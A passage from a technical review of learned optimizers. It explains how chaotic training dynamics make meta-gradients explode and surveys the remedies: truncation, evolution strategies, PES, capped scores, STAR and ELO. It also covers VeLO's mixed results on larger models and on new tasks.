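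Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what this rule does as the learning rate $\alpha$ increases, using a loss that differs only by a constant. The minima stay stable up to $\alpha=1$. Just above that, the weight alternates between two values on either side of a minimum. At about 1.24 the two values become four. As $\alpha$ increases further, the four become eight, and more doublings follow at ever smaller intervals up to about 1.30. Above that, the weight moves chaotically, except in some ranges of $\alpha$ where its motion is periodic again. From about 1.60, the weight can jump between valleys.

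At $\alpha=2$ the motion has an exact solution. Setting $y=\sqrt2\,x$ turns the rule into

$$y_{t+1}=3y_t-y_t^3 .$$

Any $y_t$ between $-2$ and 2 can be written as $y_t=2\sin\psi_t$. The identity $\sin3\psi=3\sin\psi-4\sin^3\psi$ then gives $y_{t+1}=2\sin3\psi_t$, so each step triples the angle and any error in it, while $y$ stays between $-2$ and 2. The Lyapunov exponent is $\ln3\approx1.10$ for almost every starting value. Since $3^{21}\approx10^{10}$, an error of $10^{-10}$ grows to order 1 in about 21 steps. Knowing the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about two steps, so the sixteen digits of ordinary computer arithmetic allow a forecast of about 34 steps.

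The meta-parameter here is $\alpha$, and the derivative of the weight $x_t$ with respect to $\alpha$ also grows like $3^t$. Lowering $\alpha$ by a ten-billionth makes the weight quite different within about two dozen steps.

This rule is plain gradient descent, so chaos doesn't require a learned rule. It can also occur with more than one weight. In *From Stability to Chaos*, Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) proved that an equivalent cubic map describes gradient descent in certain two-layer networks with quadratic activation functions, and they found similar phases in simulations with less restricted data. The learning rate has to be high, though. Both hand-written and learned rules can be chaotic at some settings and not at others.

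### What happens with a learned optimizer

Metz, Freeman and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a small but real case of meta-training. They took a learned optimizer from an earlier paper and used it to train a network with two layers of 32 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Every step used the same batch of data, so nothing in a run was random. They moved the meta-parameters along a straight line and computed the meta-loss, the average log loss over the unroll, for several unroll lengths.

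The meta-loss was a smooth curve for short unrolls, but for longer ones it was smooth in some stretches and sharply jagged in others. The experimenters also added slight random noise (standard deviation 0.01) to the meta-parameters and measured how much the meta-gradient varied across the noisy copies. As the unroll got longer, this variance grew modestly at some points on the line and exponentially at others.

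Metz and colleagues (2021) report that they picked the plot's starting rule and direction from ten candidates to highlight the instability, and that many randomly chosen directions gave flat, well-behaved curves. Their result therefore shows that unstable regions can lie very close to stable ones, but not how common such regions are. It also comes from one small network and one batch.

Some evidence suggests that meta-training moves towards rules whose results change greatly when the rules change slightly. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) estimated the meta-gradient in two ways throughout meta-training. One method differentiated back through the unroll, and the other only compared the scores of perturbed rules. As the rule improved, the variance of the first estimate rose by some 25 orders of magnitude,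 from about five orders below that of the second to about twenty above it, while the variance of the second stayed constant. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's argument that an outer loop moves towards the fractal edge of trainability.

The 2019 paper also includes a comparison with Adam. The experimenters used Adam to train a small network for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of only 1%, with every random choice fixed. The runs started with the same weights but ended with very different ones. However, these learning rates are around 150 times Adam's usual default of 0.001, and the plot shows weights, not losses.

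Meta-gradients through hand-designed training are sometimes well behaved. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) differentiated through 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and used the result to tune 800 learning rates, one for each step and group of weights. Averaged over 100 seeds, the gradient varied smoothly from one training step to the next. But 100 steps is a short run, and *Gradients are Not All You Need* and its 2019 predecessor, which concern the same product of per-step derivatives, both found that the problems increased with the number of steps.

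An exploding meta-gradient first disrupts the search for a rule. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which the outer loop often resumed inner runs from saved states to train the rule on later stages of training. Early in meta-training, this exposed a rule that had had little training to regions where it was prone to fail. The resulting noisy meta-gradients made meta-training unstable and, in severe cases, caused it to collapse.

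### Why the average can be smooth

When Metz and colleagues averaged the jagged meta-loss over the noisy copies of the rule, they got a smooth curve. The slope of this curve is the average of the copies' slopes, which vary wildly but almost cancel because they are large in both the positive and negative directions.

Define the smoothed meta-loss as $M_\sigma(\phi)=\mathbb{E}[M(\phi+\sigma\varepsilon)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of independent standard normal random numbers. Moving $\phi$ only moves the centre of the noise, so the gradient can be written without differentiating $M$ at all:

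$$\nabla M_\sigma(\phi)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,M(\phi+\sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

If the meta-loss $M$ always lies between 0 and 1, the slope of $M_\sigma$ in any direction can't exceed about $0.4/\sigma$, however steep $M$ itself is. For $\sigma = 0.01$, that limit is 40. A run that diverges can have an arbitrarily large loss, so in practice someone has to cap the loss to guarantee this limit.

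Metz and colleagues illustrate the effect by adding a ripple, $0.1\sin(kx)$, to a shallow parabola. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.3$ multiplies the ripple's height by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. At $k=20$, the smoothed ripple's height is less than two billionths, while the original ripple's slope swings between $-2$ and 2. Increasing $k$ makes the original ripple steeper and the smoothed one flatter.

Even when an average is smooth, its slope can be hard to estimate from the slopes of individual samples. The error of an average over $N$ samples falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so if individual slopes typically have a size around $10^{10}$, reducing the error to about 1 takes $10^{20}$ samples. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *PIPPS* when they trained controllers on simulated trajectories. The directions of their gradients became essentially random, and they judged that even millions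 of samples would not be enough. Estimates that avoided differentiating through the trajectory were accurate with a few hundred samples. Evolution strategies also avoid this differentiation.

The smoothed curve gives only the expected score of a randomly perturbed rule. A user might want the score of one particular rule, which can be anywhere within the jagged band.

### From useless gradients to unpredictable results

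To forecast a result, someone needs to know how tall the jagged parts of the meta-loss are, but the derivative measures how steep they are. The double-well example shows how different steepness and height can be.

At $\alpha=2$ the loss at each step is $-\tfrac14\sin^2(2\psi_t)$, which moves erratically between $-\tfrac14$ and 0. For almost every starting angle, its long-run average is $-\tfrac18$. If the starting angle is uniformly random, the average over $T$ steps has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{128\,T}$, which is about 0.002 for 2,000 steps. The derivative of this 2,000-step average with respect to $\alpha$ is a number with roughly 950 digits. The meta-gradient is therefore useless, even though the meta-loss is predictable to within a few thousandths.

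Climate scientists and engineers met this gap before machine learning did. Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012), in *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations*, discuss the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of fluid heated from below. As the temperature difference increases, the average rate of heat transfer rises with a slope of about 1. Differentiating through a long simulation can give a value more than $10^{100}$ times too large. The two figures are compatible because, over any interval, the derivatives have to average out to the ordinary slope:

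$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{s}^{s+\Delta}\frac{d\bar J}{ds'}\,ds'=\frac{\bar J(s+\Delta)-\bar J(s)}{\Delta},$$

where $\bar J$ is the average heat transfer and $s$ measures the temperature difference. The derivative swings between enormous positive and negative values, each of which applies only over an unimaginably small interval.

Chaos makes an individual path impossible to forecast. In the double well, for example, we can predict how likely each loss value is at step 2,000, but not which one will occur. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) makes the same distinction with a map that repeatedly cuts and stretches an interval. A short formula gives the map's average reward, and an estimate from random sampling converges to the correct gradient, while the estimate from differentiation grows without bound. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that when a model's training never settled,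 averaging its predictions over the course of the run stabilised the test error.

Yom's further conclusion, that gradient descent is unfit to produce systems that learn, is too strong. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) computed exact meta-gradients through entire training runs. With standard training routines, these meta-gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They became useful after modest changes to an image classifier, such as a wider network, a smaller final output and a different position for its normalisation layers, with little loss of accuracy.

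Meta-gradients also failed with standard training routines, yet ordinary training with hand-designed rules gives nearly the same final loss from seed to seed and follows scaling laws. This suggests that useless meta-gradients do not imply unpredictable results. The comparison is loose, because Engstrom and colleagues used different networks from the scaling studies and differentiated with respect to things like the pixels of training images. Still, the failure with standard routines is hard to reconcile with the idea that exploding meta-gradients are a special weakness of learned rules.

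A small meta-gradient doesn't guarantee a predictable result either. Suppose the double-well run spends 30 steps at a learning rate of 2 and then 100 steps at 0.25. It settles in whichever valley it is in when the learning rate drops. The final loss is $-\tfrac14$ either way, but whether the run ends at $x=1$ or $x=-1$ is practically a coin toss. Yet the derivative of the final position with respect to the initial learning rate is almost always close to zero, because the later steps shrink every small change. If one valley were deeper, the meta-loss would be flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. In an example by Metz and colleagues (2019), a weight moves through two valleys of unequal depth, and the meta-parameter is the amount of momentum. As the runs get longer, the meta-loss develops near-vertical cliffs at the momentum values where the weight switches valleys. The meta-gradient on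 the flat parts can't be used to locate these cliffs.

An exploding meta-gradient shows that training is sensitive to small changes. If it explodes at the $\phi$ that someone actually uses, the Jacobians of that run also amplify small changes in the weights. The explosion doesn't show how large the resulting differences in loss are, so they have to be measured separately.

Even a predictable average can change abruptly when the rule or the task changes. *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems* (2018) studies simple chaotic maps whose long-run averages don't respond smoothly to a parameter change. A large collection of such maps can respond smoothly if their parameters are smoothly distributed, which suggests that averaging a meta-loss over varied tasks may make it respond more smoothly. A follow-up, *Linear response for macroscopic observables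 in high-dimensional systems* (2019), notes that part of the argument may not carry over to other systems.

The double well is an extreme case. Multiplying the loss by 1.001 has the same effect as raising the learning rate $\alpha$ from 2 to 2.002, and above 2 almost every run diverges. Someone who measured the average loss over a thousand runs at $\alpha=2$, and found it steady to three decimal places, could not tell from this that a task only 0.1% steeper would send the weight to infinity, typically within a few hundred steps.

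## Methods that make meta-training stable

An outer loop can't learn much from exploding meta-gradients, even when the training runs used to compute them end with predictable losses. Most remedies change how the outer loop estimates the meta-gradient. Others change the learning rule itself or the runs it is trained on. Researchers can now meta-train a useful optimizer in a few hours on one chip, but limited data suggest that repeating the meta-training can still produce rules of quite different quality.

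### Shorter windows

Truncation is the most common remedy. The outer loop cuts a run of $T$ steps into windows of $W$ steps, differentiates through one window at a time, and treats the weights at the start of each window as fixed. A meta-gradient then passes through a few Jacobians instead of thousands. The outer loop also needs less memory, and it can adjust $\phi$ after every window instead of once per run.

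Truncation biases the rule towards quick gains. Take the bowl with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, and start with an error of 1 in each. After a single step at learning rate $\alpha$, the loss is

$$50\,(1-100\alpha)^2+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $\alpha\approx0.01$. That learning rate removes the steep error at once, and with it nearly all the loss. But the shallow error then shrinks by only 1% per step, compared with 2% at the best long-run rate of 0.0198, so the run takes about twice as long. An outer loop that scores only the first step would still choose 0.01.

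The bias can persist even when the windows together cover the whole run. Metz and colleagues (2019) meta-trained a single number, Adam's learning rate, for a small network that classified handwritten digits. They started it at 0.001, close to the best value, and divided 10,000 steps into windows of various lengths. With short windows, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and made the meta-loss worse, because the sum of the truncated meta-gradients pointed away from the true meta-gradient. Windows of 1,000 steps or more gave better results.

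This 2019 paper found that meta-gradients for learned optimizers explode over long windows and are misleading over short ones. Later work builds on this diagnosis.

### Sampling instead of differentiating

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the explosion by comparing the scores of perturbed rules. To reduce noise, researchers usually test each perturbation together with its opposite:

$$\hat g^{\,\text{ES}}=\frac{1}{2\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon^{(i)}\Big[M\big(\phi+\sigma\varepsilon^{(i)}\big)-M\big(\phi-\sigma\varepsilon^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

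Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $M$ is the meta-loss and $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbations. Each $\varepsilon^{(i)}$ is a vector with one standard normal random number per meta-parameter. Each pair contributes a direction, weighted by the difference between its two scores. On average, the result equals the slope of the smoothed meta-loss. The method also works for scores that have no useful derivative, such as accuracy.

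Estimating the gradient this way takes many runs. Where the meta-loss is nearly linear with gradient $g$, a single pair of runs gives the estimate $(\varepsilon\cdot g)\,\varepsilon$. This estimate is correct on average, but with $d$ meta-parameters its total variance is $(d+1)\,|g|^2$. For the 197-parameter optimizer, the typical error from one pair is about 14 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the gradient's length takes about 200 pairs, or about 800,000 inner steps if each run lasts 2,000. An outer loop can use fewer pairs because Adam averages successive estimates, and the runs can be divided among many computers.

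Where the meta-loss is smooth, differentiation is far more accurate than ES, so Metz and colleagues (2019) combined the two. For each meta-parameter they computed an estimate $g_{\text{d}}$ by differentiating through the perturbed runs and another, $g_{\text{ES}}$, from the scores alone. They then weighted each by the inverse of its measured variance:

$$g=\frac{g_{\text{d}}/s_{\text{d}}^2+g_{\text{ES}}/s_{\text{ES}}^2}{1/s_{\text{d}}^2+1/s_{\text{ES}}^2}.$$

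If the variances $s_{\text{d}}^2$ and $s_{\text{ES}}^2$ are 1 and 100, the differentiated estimate gets 99% of the weight. As the variance of the differentiated estimate exploded during meta-training, nearly all the weight moved to the ES estimate. Each sample requires two forward and two backward passes through the unroll.

The experimenters also lengthened the windows gradually, from 50 steps to 10,000. Using 128 processors, they produced a rule that trained small image classifiers faster than tuned Adam, even counting the extra computing time per step. Either estimator alone did worse than the two combined. Windows fixed at 10 or 100 steps gave poor rules, and windows fixed at 1,000 steps gave results that varied greatly between seeds.

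### Carrying perturbations from window to window

ES also becomes biased when the outer loop applies it one window at a time. The perturbed copies all start a window from the same saved weights, so comparing them misses the effect that $\phi$ had on those weights. Suppose $\phi$ is a single number, and raising it by a small amount $x$ changes the loss in the second window by $+x$ directly and by $-3x$ through the weights inherited from the first. The true slope is $-2$, so the outer loop should raise $\phi$, but truncated ES estimates a slope of $+1$, which makes the outer loop lower it.

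Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed this bias. In persistent evolution strategies (PES), each perturbed copy keeps its own weights from one window to the next. It receives a fresh perturbation in every window, and the estimate multiplies each window's score by the sum of all the perturbations so far:

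$$\hat g^{\,\text{PES}}=\frac{1}{2\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k^{(i)}\Big[M_k^{+(i)}-M_k^{-(i)}\Big],\qquad \xi_k^{(i)}=\varepsilon_1^{(i)}+\dots+\varepsilon_k^{(i)}.$$

The run has $K=T/W$ windows, and pair $i$ receives the perturbation $\varepsilon_j^{(i)}$ in window $j$. For pair $i$, window $k$ contributes $M_k^{+(i)}$ to the meta-loss of the copy that adds the perturbations and $M_k^{-(i)}$ to the meta-loss of the copy that subtracts them. The outer loop can use each window's term as soon as the window ends.

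In the example, the second window contributes

$$(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)(-3\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2).$$

The average of $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ is zero and the average of each square is 1, which leaves $-3+1=-2$, the true slope.

Vicol and colleagues tested PES on a learned optimizer with 1,000-step runs and four-step windows, and PES reached lower losses than truncated ES. The estimate is strictly unbiased only if $\phi$ stays fixed during a run. But the outer loop changes $\phi$ after each window, so the copies have weights that older versions of the rule produced. Small meta-updates limit this error but slow meta-training.

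PES can also be noisy, because the sum $\xi_k$ grows as perturbations accumulate. Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, found that drawing one perturbation per run and reusing it in every window reduces this noise. In the two-window example, the estimate becomes $-2\varepsilon^2$, which has the same average but a variance of 8 instead of 24. They proved that reuse gives the lowest variance of any schedule for refreshing the noise when the scores respond linearly to perturbations. In a test with 1,762 meta-parameters and 1,000-step runs, PES took five times as long to reach a loss that the new method reached early on, ES on full runs took nine times as long, and truncated ES never reached it.

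### Limiting the damage from failed runs

A perturbed rule can fail so badly that its score outweighs all the others. *Learn2Hop* (Merchant, Metz and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem with a learned optimizer that searches for low-energy arrangements of atoms. In one of the paper's models, the energy of two very close atoms grows as the inverse twelfth power of the distance between them, so halving the distance multiplies the energy by about 4,000. Capping the size of the meta-gradient, the usual fix, did not stop meta-training from diverging.

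They capped the scores instead, replacing $M(\phi\pm\sigma\varepsilon)$ with

$$\min\big[M(\phi),\,M(\phi\pm\sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

so that no perturbed rule counts as worse than the current one. After 300 to 400 meta-training steps, ordinary ES began to produce rules that found the best arrangements, but it later lost this ability. With capped scores, meta-training kept it.

The cap requires one more run per estimate, and it discards information about nearby failures. If one copy fails catastrophically and its opposite only matches the current rule, both count as equal to $M(\phi)$, so the pair contributes nothing to the estimate and doesn't move the outer loop away from the failure. A rule trained this way could work well while being very close to settings that fail, which would matter if a new task had the same effect as a small change in the rule.

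### Building stability into the rule

The methods so far leave the rule free to make training diverge. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, restricted the rule itself, guided by a model simple enough to solve. Its loss is a bowl whose lowest point $c_t$ moves at random at each step, like the noise from small batches of data:

$$L_t(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-c_t)^\top H(\theta-c_t).$$

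The rule multiplies the gradient by $\alpha I+P$, where $\alpha$ is an ordinary learning rate chosen by hand and the matrix $P$ holds the meta-parameters. Substituting the gradient $H(\theta_t-c_t)$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=A\,\theta_t+(I-A)\,c_t,\qquad A=I-(\alpha I+P)H .$$

With a single weight, $A$ is a number $a=1-(\alpha+p)h$. If the bowl stays still with its lowest point at zero, the loss after $t$ steps and its derivative with respect to the meta-parameter $p$ are

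$$L_t=\tfrac12\,h\,a^{2t}\,\theta_0^2,\qquad \frac{dL_t}{dp}=-t\,h^2a^{2t-1}\theta_0^2 .$$

Both grow without limit if $a$ is larger than 1 in size, and both shrink towards zero if it is smaller. With many weights, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ determines this instead, and random movement of the bowl makes the variance of the meta-gradient explode as well. So in this model, unstable training generally means unstable meta-gradients. A linear system can't be chaotic and stay bounded, so the model can't represent the double well's behaviour at a learning rate of 2, where the meta-gradient explodes while the average loss stays steady.

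Harrison and colleagues proved that training is stable if the eigenvalues of $P$ are real and lie between $-\alpha$ and $2/h_{\max}-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the hand-designed term and $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If $h_{\max}=100$, this range is 0 to 0.02 without the hand-designed term ($\alpha=0$). Setting $\alpha=0.01$ shifts it to $-0.01$ to 0.01. The new range is the same width but centred on zero, and an untrained rule's outputs tend to scatter around that value. In a two-weight test, a good choice of $\alpha$ led to nearly optimal rules within 1,000 meta-training steps. Poor choices took up to 100 times as many steps or failed.

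The experimenters then modified the 197-parameter optimizer of Metz and colleagues (2022) to make STAR. They added a hand-designed step based on Adam and momentum, with its size controlled by the small network. They also divided the network's own step by a running measure of gradient size, as Adam does. Finally, they applied strong weight decay to the meta-parameters, which keeps the network's contribution small.

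After meta-training on 2,000-step runs, the original optimizer diverged on longer runs, while STAR remained stable for almost a hundred times as many steps. The original also diverged on a transformer with 175 times as many parameters as the network used for meta-training, but STAR worked. However, the proof covers only the bowl, and in a real network the learned part can still outweigh the hand-designed part. Too much weight decay also slows learning. Much of STAR's stability comes from limiting some of the freedom that distinguishes a learned rule from Adam.

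### Training on late, difficult steps

Stable estimates don't help with late stages of training that the outer loop rarely reaches. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) addresses this with a method called ELO. After each unroll, ELO saves the state with the lowest loss, just before progress stalled or reversed. The next unroll starts from that state with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from fresh weights. Several unrolls in a row can continue from saved states, so unrolls of ordinary length reach much later stages of training. In one test, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the latest step reached from 5,153 to 91,221.

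Frequent restarts alone can make meta-training collapse, so ELO begins by imitating a hand-designed optimizer. At each step, both optimizers propose new weights, and the run continues from a blend that gives the learned rule a share $q$. The meta-loss uses the same share:

$$M=(1-q)\,M_{\text{imitation}}+q\,M_{\text{task}} .$$

The share $q$ rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training. The imitation term separately penalises differences in the direction and length of the two updates, and results were best when direction received 70% of the weighting. Imitation alone stabilised meta-training, and adding restarts further improved long runs. AdamW was the best teacher for a rule that treats each weight separately. For Celo2, which works on whole matrices, the best teacher was Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix roughly orthogonal.

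On a single H100 chip, meta-training with ELO took 4 hours 23 minutes for the simpler rule, 36% longer than without ELO, and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2, 24% longer. By contrast, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, put the computing time for VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, at 4,000 months on one of Google's TPU chips. Their own optimizer needed 24 GPU-hours.

In the ELO experiments, the researchers meta-trained learning rules on four sets of tiny images, using a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. They then used these rules to train language models, after tuning the learning rate and weight decay for every optimizer. The ELO version of Celo2 reached a lower validation loss than AdamW and Muon on GPT-2 models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon did best on a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens of text, although the ELO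 version still did better than ordinary Celo2.

The result at 124 million parameters is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the restart probability partly by its results on that same task. They did this because their screening task, an image task that needs less compute, did not predict the best setting for the language model. The lowest restart probability gave the best loss on the image task, but the language model did better with higher ones.

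### How much repeated meta-training runs differ

Even with these remedies, outer loops with different seeds can produce rules of different quality. Metz and colleagues (2019) saw such variation despite their combined estimator, and selected the best rule by its meta-training loss. In a variant of their task where the image classifiers used batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling a layer's outputs), four of five seeds led to rules that beat Adam with a tuned learning rate, but none beat a version of Adam with eight tuned settings. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the four-in-five success rate is wide, from about 28% to 99%.

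Better estimates of the meta-gradient seem to reduce this spread. Vicol and colleagues found PES more consistent than truncated ES across different starting values of the meta-parameters. Metz and colleagues (2022) used PES to meta-train learned optimizers with hidden layers from 2 to 256 units wide, and found that the wider ones performed better and differed less between seeds. How well the rules transferred to other tasks seemed to depend more on the details of meta-training than on their architecture, so architecture alone isn't enough to predict transfer.

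Averages can hide how badly the worst runs do. In experiments on STAR and competing methods, Harrison and colleagues found that when a seed did poorly, its loss often diverged or oscillated far above the others. They attribute this to small instabilities that grow over long runs. In one comparison, a single failed meta-training run made a setting look bad, though that setting usually did little harm.

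ELO needs little compute, so this spread would be easy to measure. Ten repetitions for Celo2 would take less than three days on one chip. The ELO researchers report three-seed figures for image classifiers trained from scratch, with accuracies that typically vary by less than one percentage point. These figures show how consistently the optimizers train classifiers, not how consistently meta-training produces good optimizers. Someone who downloads a finished rule needs only the first kind of consistency, but a laboratory that meta-trains its own needs both. If published rules are the best of several attempts, as in the 2019 work, they are a poor guide to what a single new attempt would produce.

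## Learned optimizers on new tasks, larger models and repeated runs

Once trained, a learned optimizer usually reaches similar losses on repeated runs of the same task. Its performance on a new kind of task, a larger model or a longer run is much harder to predict. Still, recent designs that restrict the learned rule have trained models a million times larger than those used in their meta-training. Published comparisons don't show that results vary more between seeds with learned optimizers than with Adam, but with three seeds per optimizer, they could easily miss a threefold difference in that variation.

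### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Metz and colleagues (2022), who built the 197-parameter optimizer, compared four kinds of learned optimizer. They meta-trained each one on a single task, either a small fully connected network that classified pictures of clothing or a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images. At intervals during meta-training, they tested each optimizer on both of these tasks and on three others: a classifier for shrunken ImageNet photographs, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) and a small language model.

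The scores were stable on the task used for meta-training but varied widely on the other tasks, even between rules that differed only in the random starting values of their meta-parameters. As meta-training went on, some rules switched back and forth between training the unfamiliar network successfully and making it diverge.

The experimenters also ran each version of a rule with several seeds. Results for any one version varied very little between seeds, so nearly all the variation was between versions. One run of a frozen rule on a new task therefore gives a good idea of how a second run would go, but the rule's meta-training score can't replace that first run.

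Tuning a hand-designed rule can cause a milder form of the same problem. Metz and colleagues tuned the eight settings of NAdamW, a version of Adam, on the clothing task. As they tried more combinations, the best ones for that task kept improving on it, the convolutional network and the language model, but eventually got worse on the ImageNet classifier and the autoencoder.

### VeLO and the limits of scale

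If meta-training on a narrow set of tasks makes a rule erratic on other tasks, more varied training tasks might help. The largest attempt is VeLO ("versatile learned optimizer"), which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing.

For each weight matrix in the network being trained, VeLO feeds summary statistics to an LSTM with 512 units. These include the mean and variance of the weights, running averages of the gradients, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. The LSTM outputs the parameters of a tiny network like the one in the 197-parameter optimizer, and this tiny network computes the change to each weight. The tiny network can therefore behave differently for each matrix and at each stage of training, although VeLO's meta-parameters, which belong to the LSTM, stay fixed.

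A program generated the meta-training tasks by randomly combining network types, sizes, data sets, batch sizes and activation functions. It also distorted some tasks, for example by delaying the gradients or lowering the numerical precision. The meta-loss was the training loss at the end of a run. The outer loop estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies on complete runs, and rescaled each task's contribution to the same length so that tasks with large losses would not dominate. Meta-training ran on between 1,000 and 4,000 chips for about four weeks.

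Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks similar to those in meta-training. On about half of them, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat NAdamW on more than 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW had 1,000 tuning attempts on each. It performed well on some kinds of network absent from meta-training too, including models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

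Metz and colleagues report that VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters, and Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million. In a family of vision transformers (transformers that take images as input), VeLO matched or beat Adam on the smaller models but clearly lost to it at 650 million parameters. Adam had an advantage in this comparison, because people had spent more than a year tuning its settings for these models. The hand-designed optimizer had no such advantage in a test on an 8-billion-parameter language model, where it was untuned and VeLO used batches four times as large. VeLO's single run was still unstable and did worse at equal numbers of steps. Few of VeLO's meta-training tasks had as many as 25 million parameters.

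Training runs on a smaller language model, with 100 million parameters, showed how such a failure can arise. Many of the runs diverged. The researchers traced this to activations (the numbers that pass between layers) that kept growing until the computer's arithmetic could no longer handle them accurately. Adding a very slight weight decay fixed the problem. They think the growth appeared because these runs were so much larger than the meta-training tasks. If so, a forecast based on small runs would have missed it.

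Longer runs caused problems as well. Most of VeLO's meta-training used runs of up to 20,000 steps, and a final phase extended this to 200,000. On a network that predicted crystal energies, 46,000 steps with VeLO gave a lower loss than 184,000 steps with a tuned baseline, and VeLO stayed well ahead up to about 150,000 steps. With a planned length of 200,000 steps or more, VeLO's own results got worse, although anyone extrapolating from the shorter runs would have expected them to improve.

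An advantage seen in small models can also disappear in larger ones. On two small transformers, VeLO could use batches about ten times as large as Adam could before its results got worse, but this advantage did not appear on the 100-million-parameter language model.

VeLO's loss curves are also hard to interpret during a run. The meta-loss counts only the final loss, so meta-training doesn't discourage a rule from letting the loss level off or even rise earlier in the run. The loss often drops sharply just before the planned end. A hand-designed learning-rate schedule can produce a similar drop, but a person chose that schedule and can plot it beforehand. VeLO's step sizes follow an implicit schedule that differs between tasks, and between matrices in the same network by as much as six orders of magnitude. Unless someone has run VeLO on a similar task before, the loss halfway through probably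 predicts the final loss poorly.

The published work also doesn't show how similar a second VeLO would be to the first. The researchers had the resources for only one full-scale meta-training run, and they adjusted it during the run. After seeing divergence on their test tasks, they went back to an earlier saved version and doubled the batch size. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated".

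### An independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs and predicting molecular properties. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. Three of their findings contradict the original claims about VeLO.

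VeLO has no learning rate to tune, but the user has to state in advance how many steps the run will last. Rezk and colleagues tried the number of steps that would fit into the benchmark's time limit, and also 75% of that number. VeLO reached the target for training performance only with the shorter length on the click-prediction task, and only with the longer length on the molecule task. The planned length therefore needs tuning, and the better choice isn't obvious beforehand.

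They also found that VeLO was not consistently better at reducing the loss. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss of the six optimizers only on the molecule task, where its validation loss (the loss on data held back from training) was the highest. On ImageNet, its training loss was higher than Adam's (0.105 compared with 0.047), but its validation loss was the lowest of the six.

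Finally, VeLO was slower than Adam at reducing the training loss. The benchmark gives an optimizer a score of 1 if it always reaches the target first. Measured by elapsed time, Adam scored 1.00 on training targets and VeLO scored 0.19. On validation targets, VeLO scored 0.71, or 0.74 with the shorter plan, and the best hand-designed optimizer scored 0.49. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO did better on validation targets because it fit the training data less closely, which reduced overfitting.

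VeLO's many successes on one collection of tasks poorly predicted its ranking on these four workloads, though four are too few to establish how good it is in general. The original tests on MLCommons tasks had compared VeLO only with Adam, and the 83 other tasks resembled those used in its meta-training.

Rezk and colleagues also report standard deviations over repeated runs. On every workload, VeLO's final loss varied no more than that of the most variable hand-designed optimizer. For the ImageNet training loss, the standard deviation was 0.003 for VeLO, 0.006 for Adam, 0.001 for NAdamW and 0.026 for gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. VeLO's weakness in these tests was in transferring to new tasks, while its results were fairly consistent across repeated runs.

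### Correcting for width

VeLO's problems may arise partly because, unlike well-tuned hand-designed optimizers, it has no rule for adjusting to model size. The adjustment needed for a layer's width can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

Consider a unit that adds up $n$ inputs $x_j$, each multiplied by a weight $W_j$. A rule that rescales its inputs, as the 197-parameter optimizer does, changes each weight by roughly the same amount $u$ whatever the width. The gradient for $W_j$ is proportional to $x_j$, so the changes tend to line up with the inputs and add together instead of cancelling:

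$$\Delta h=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta W_j\,x_j\;\approx\; n\,u\,|x| ,$$

where $h$ is the unit's total input and $|x|$ is the typical size of the $x_j$. If the rule learned on layers 128 units wide and someone applies it to a layer of 4,096, each step changes $h$ by 32 times as much. A step that was safe in meta-training can easily be too large in the wider network.

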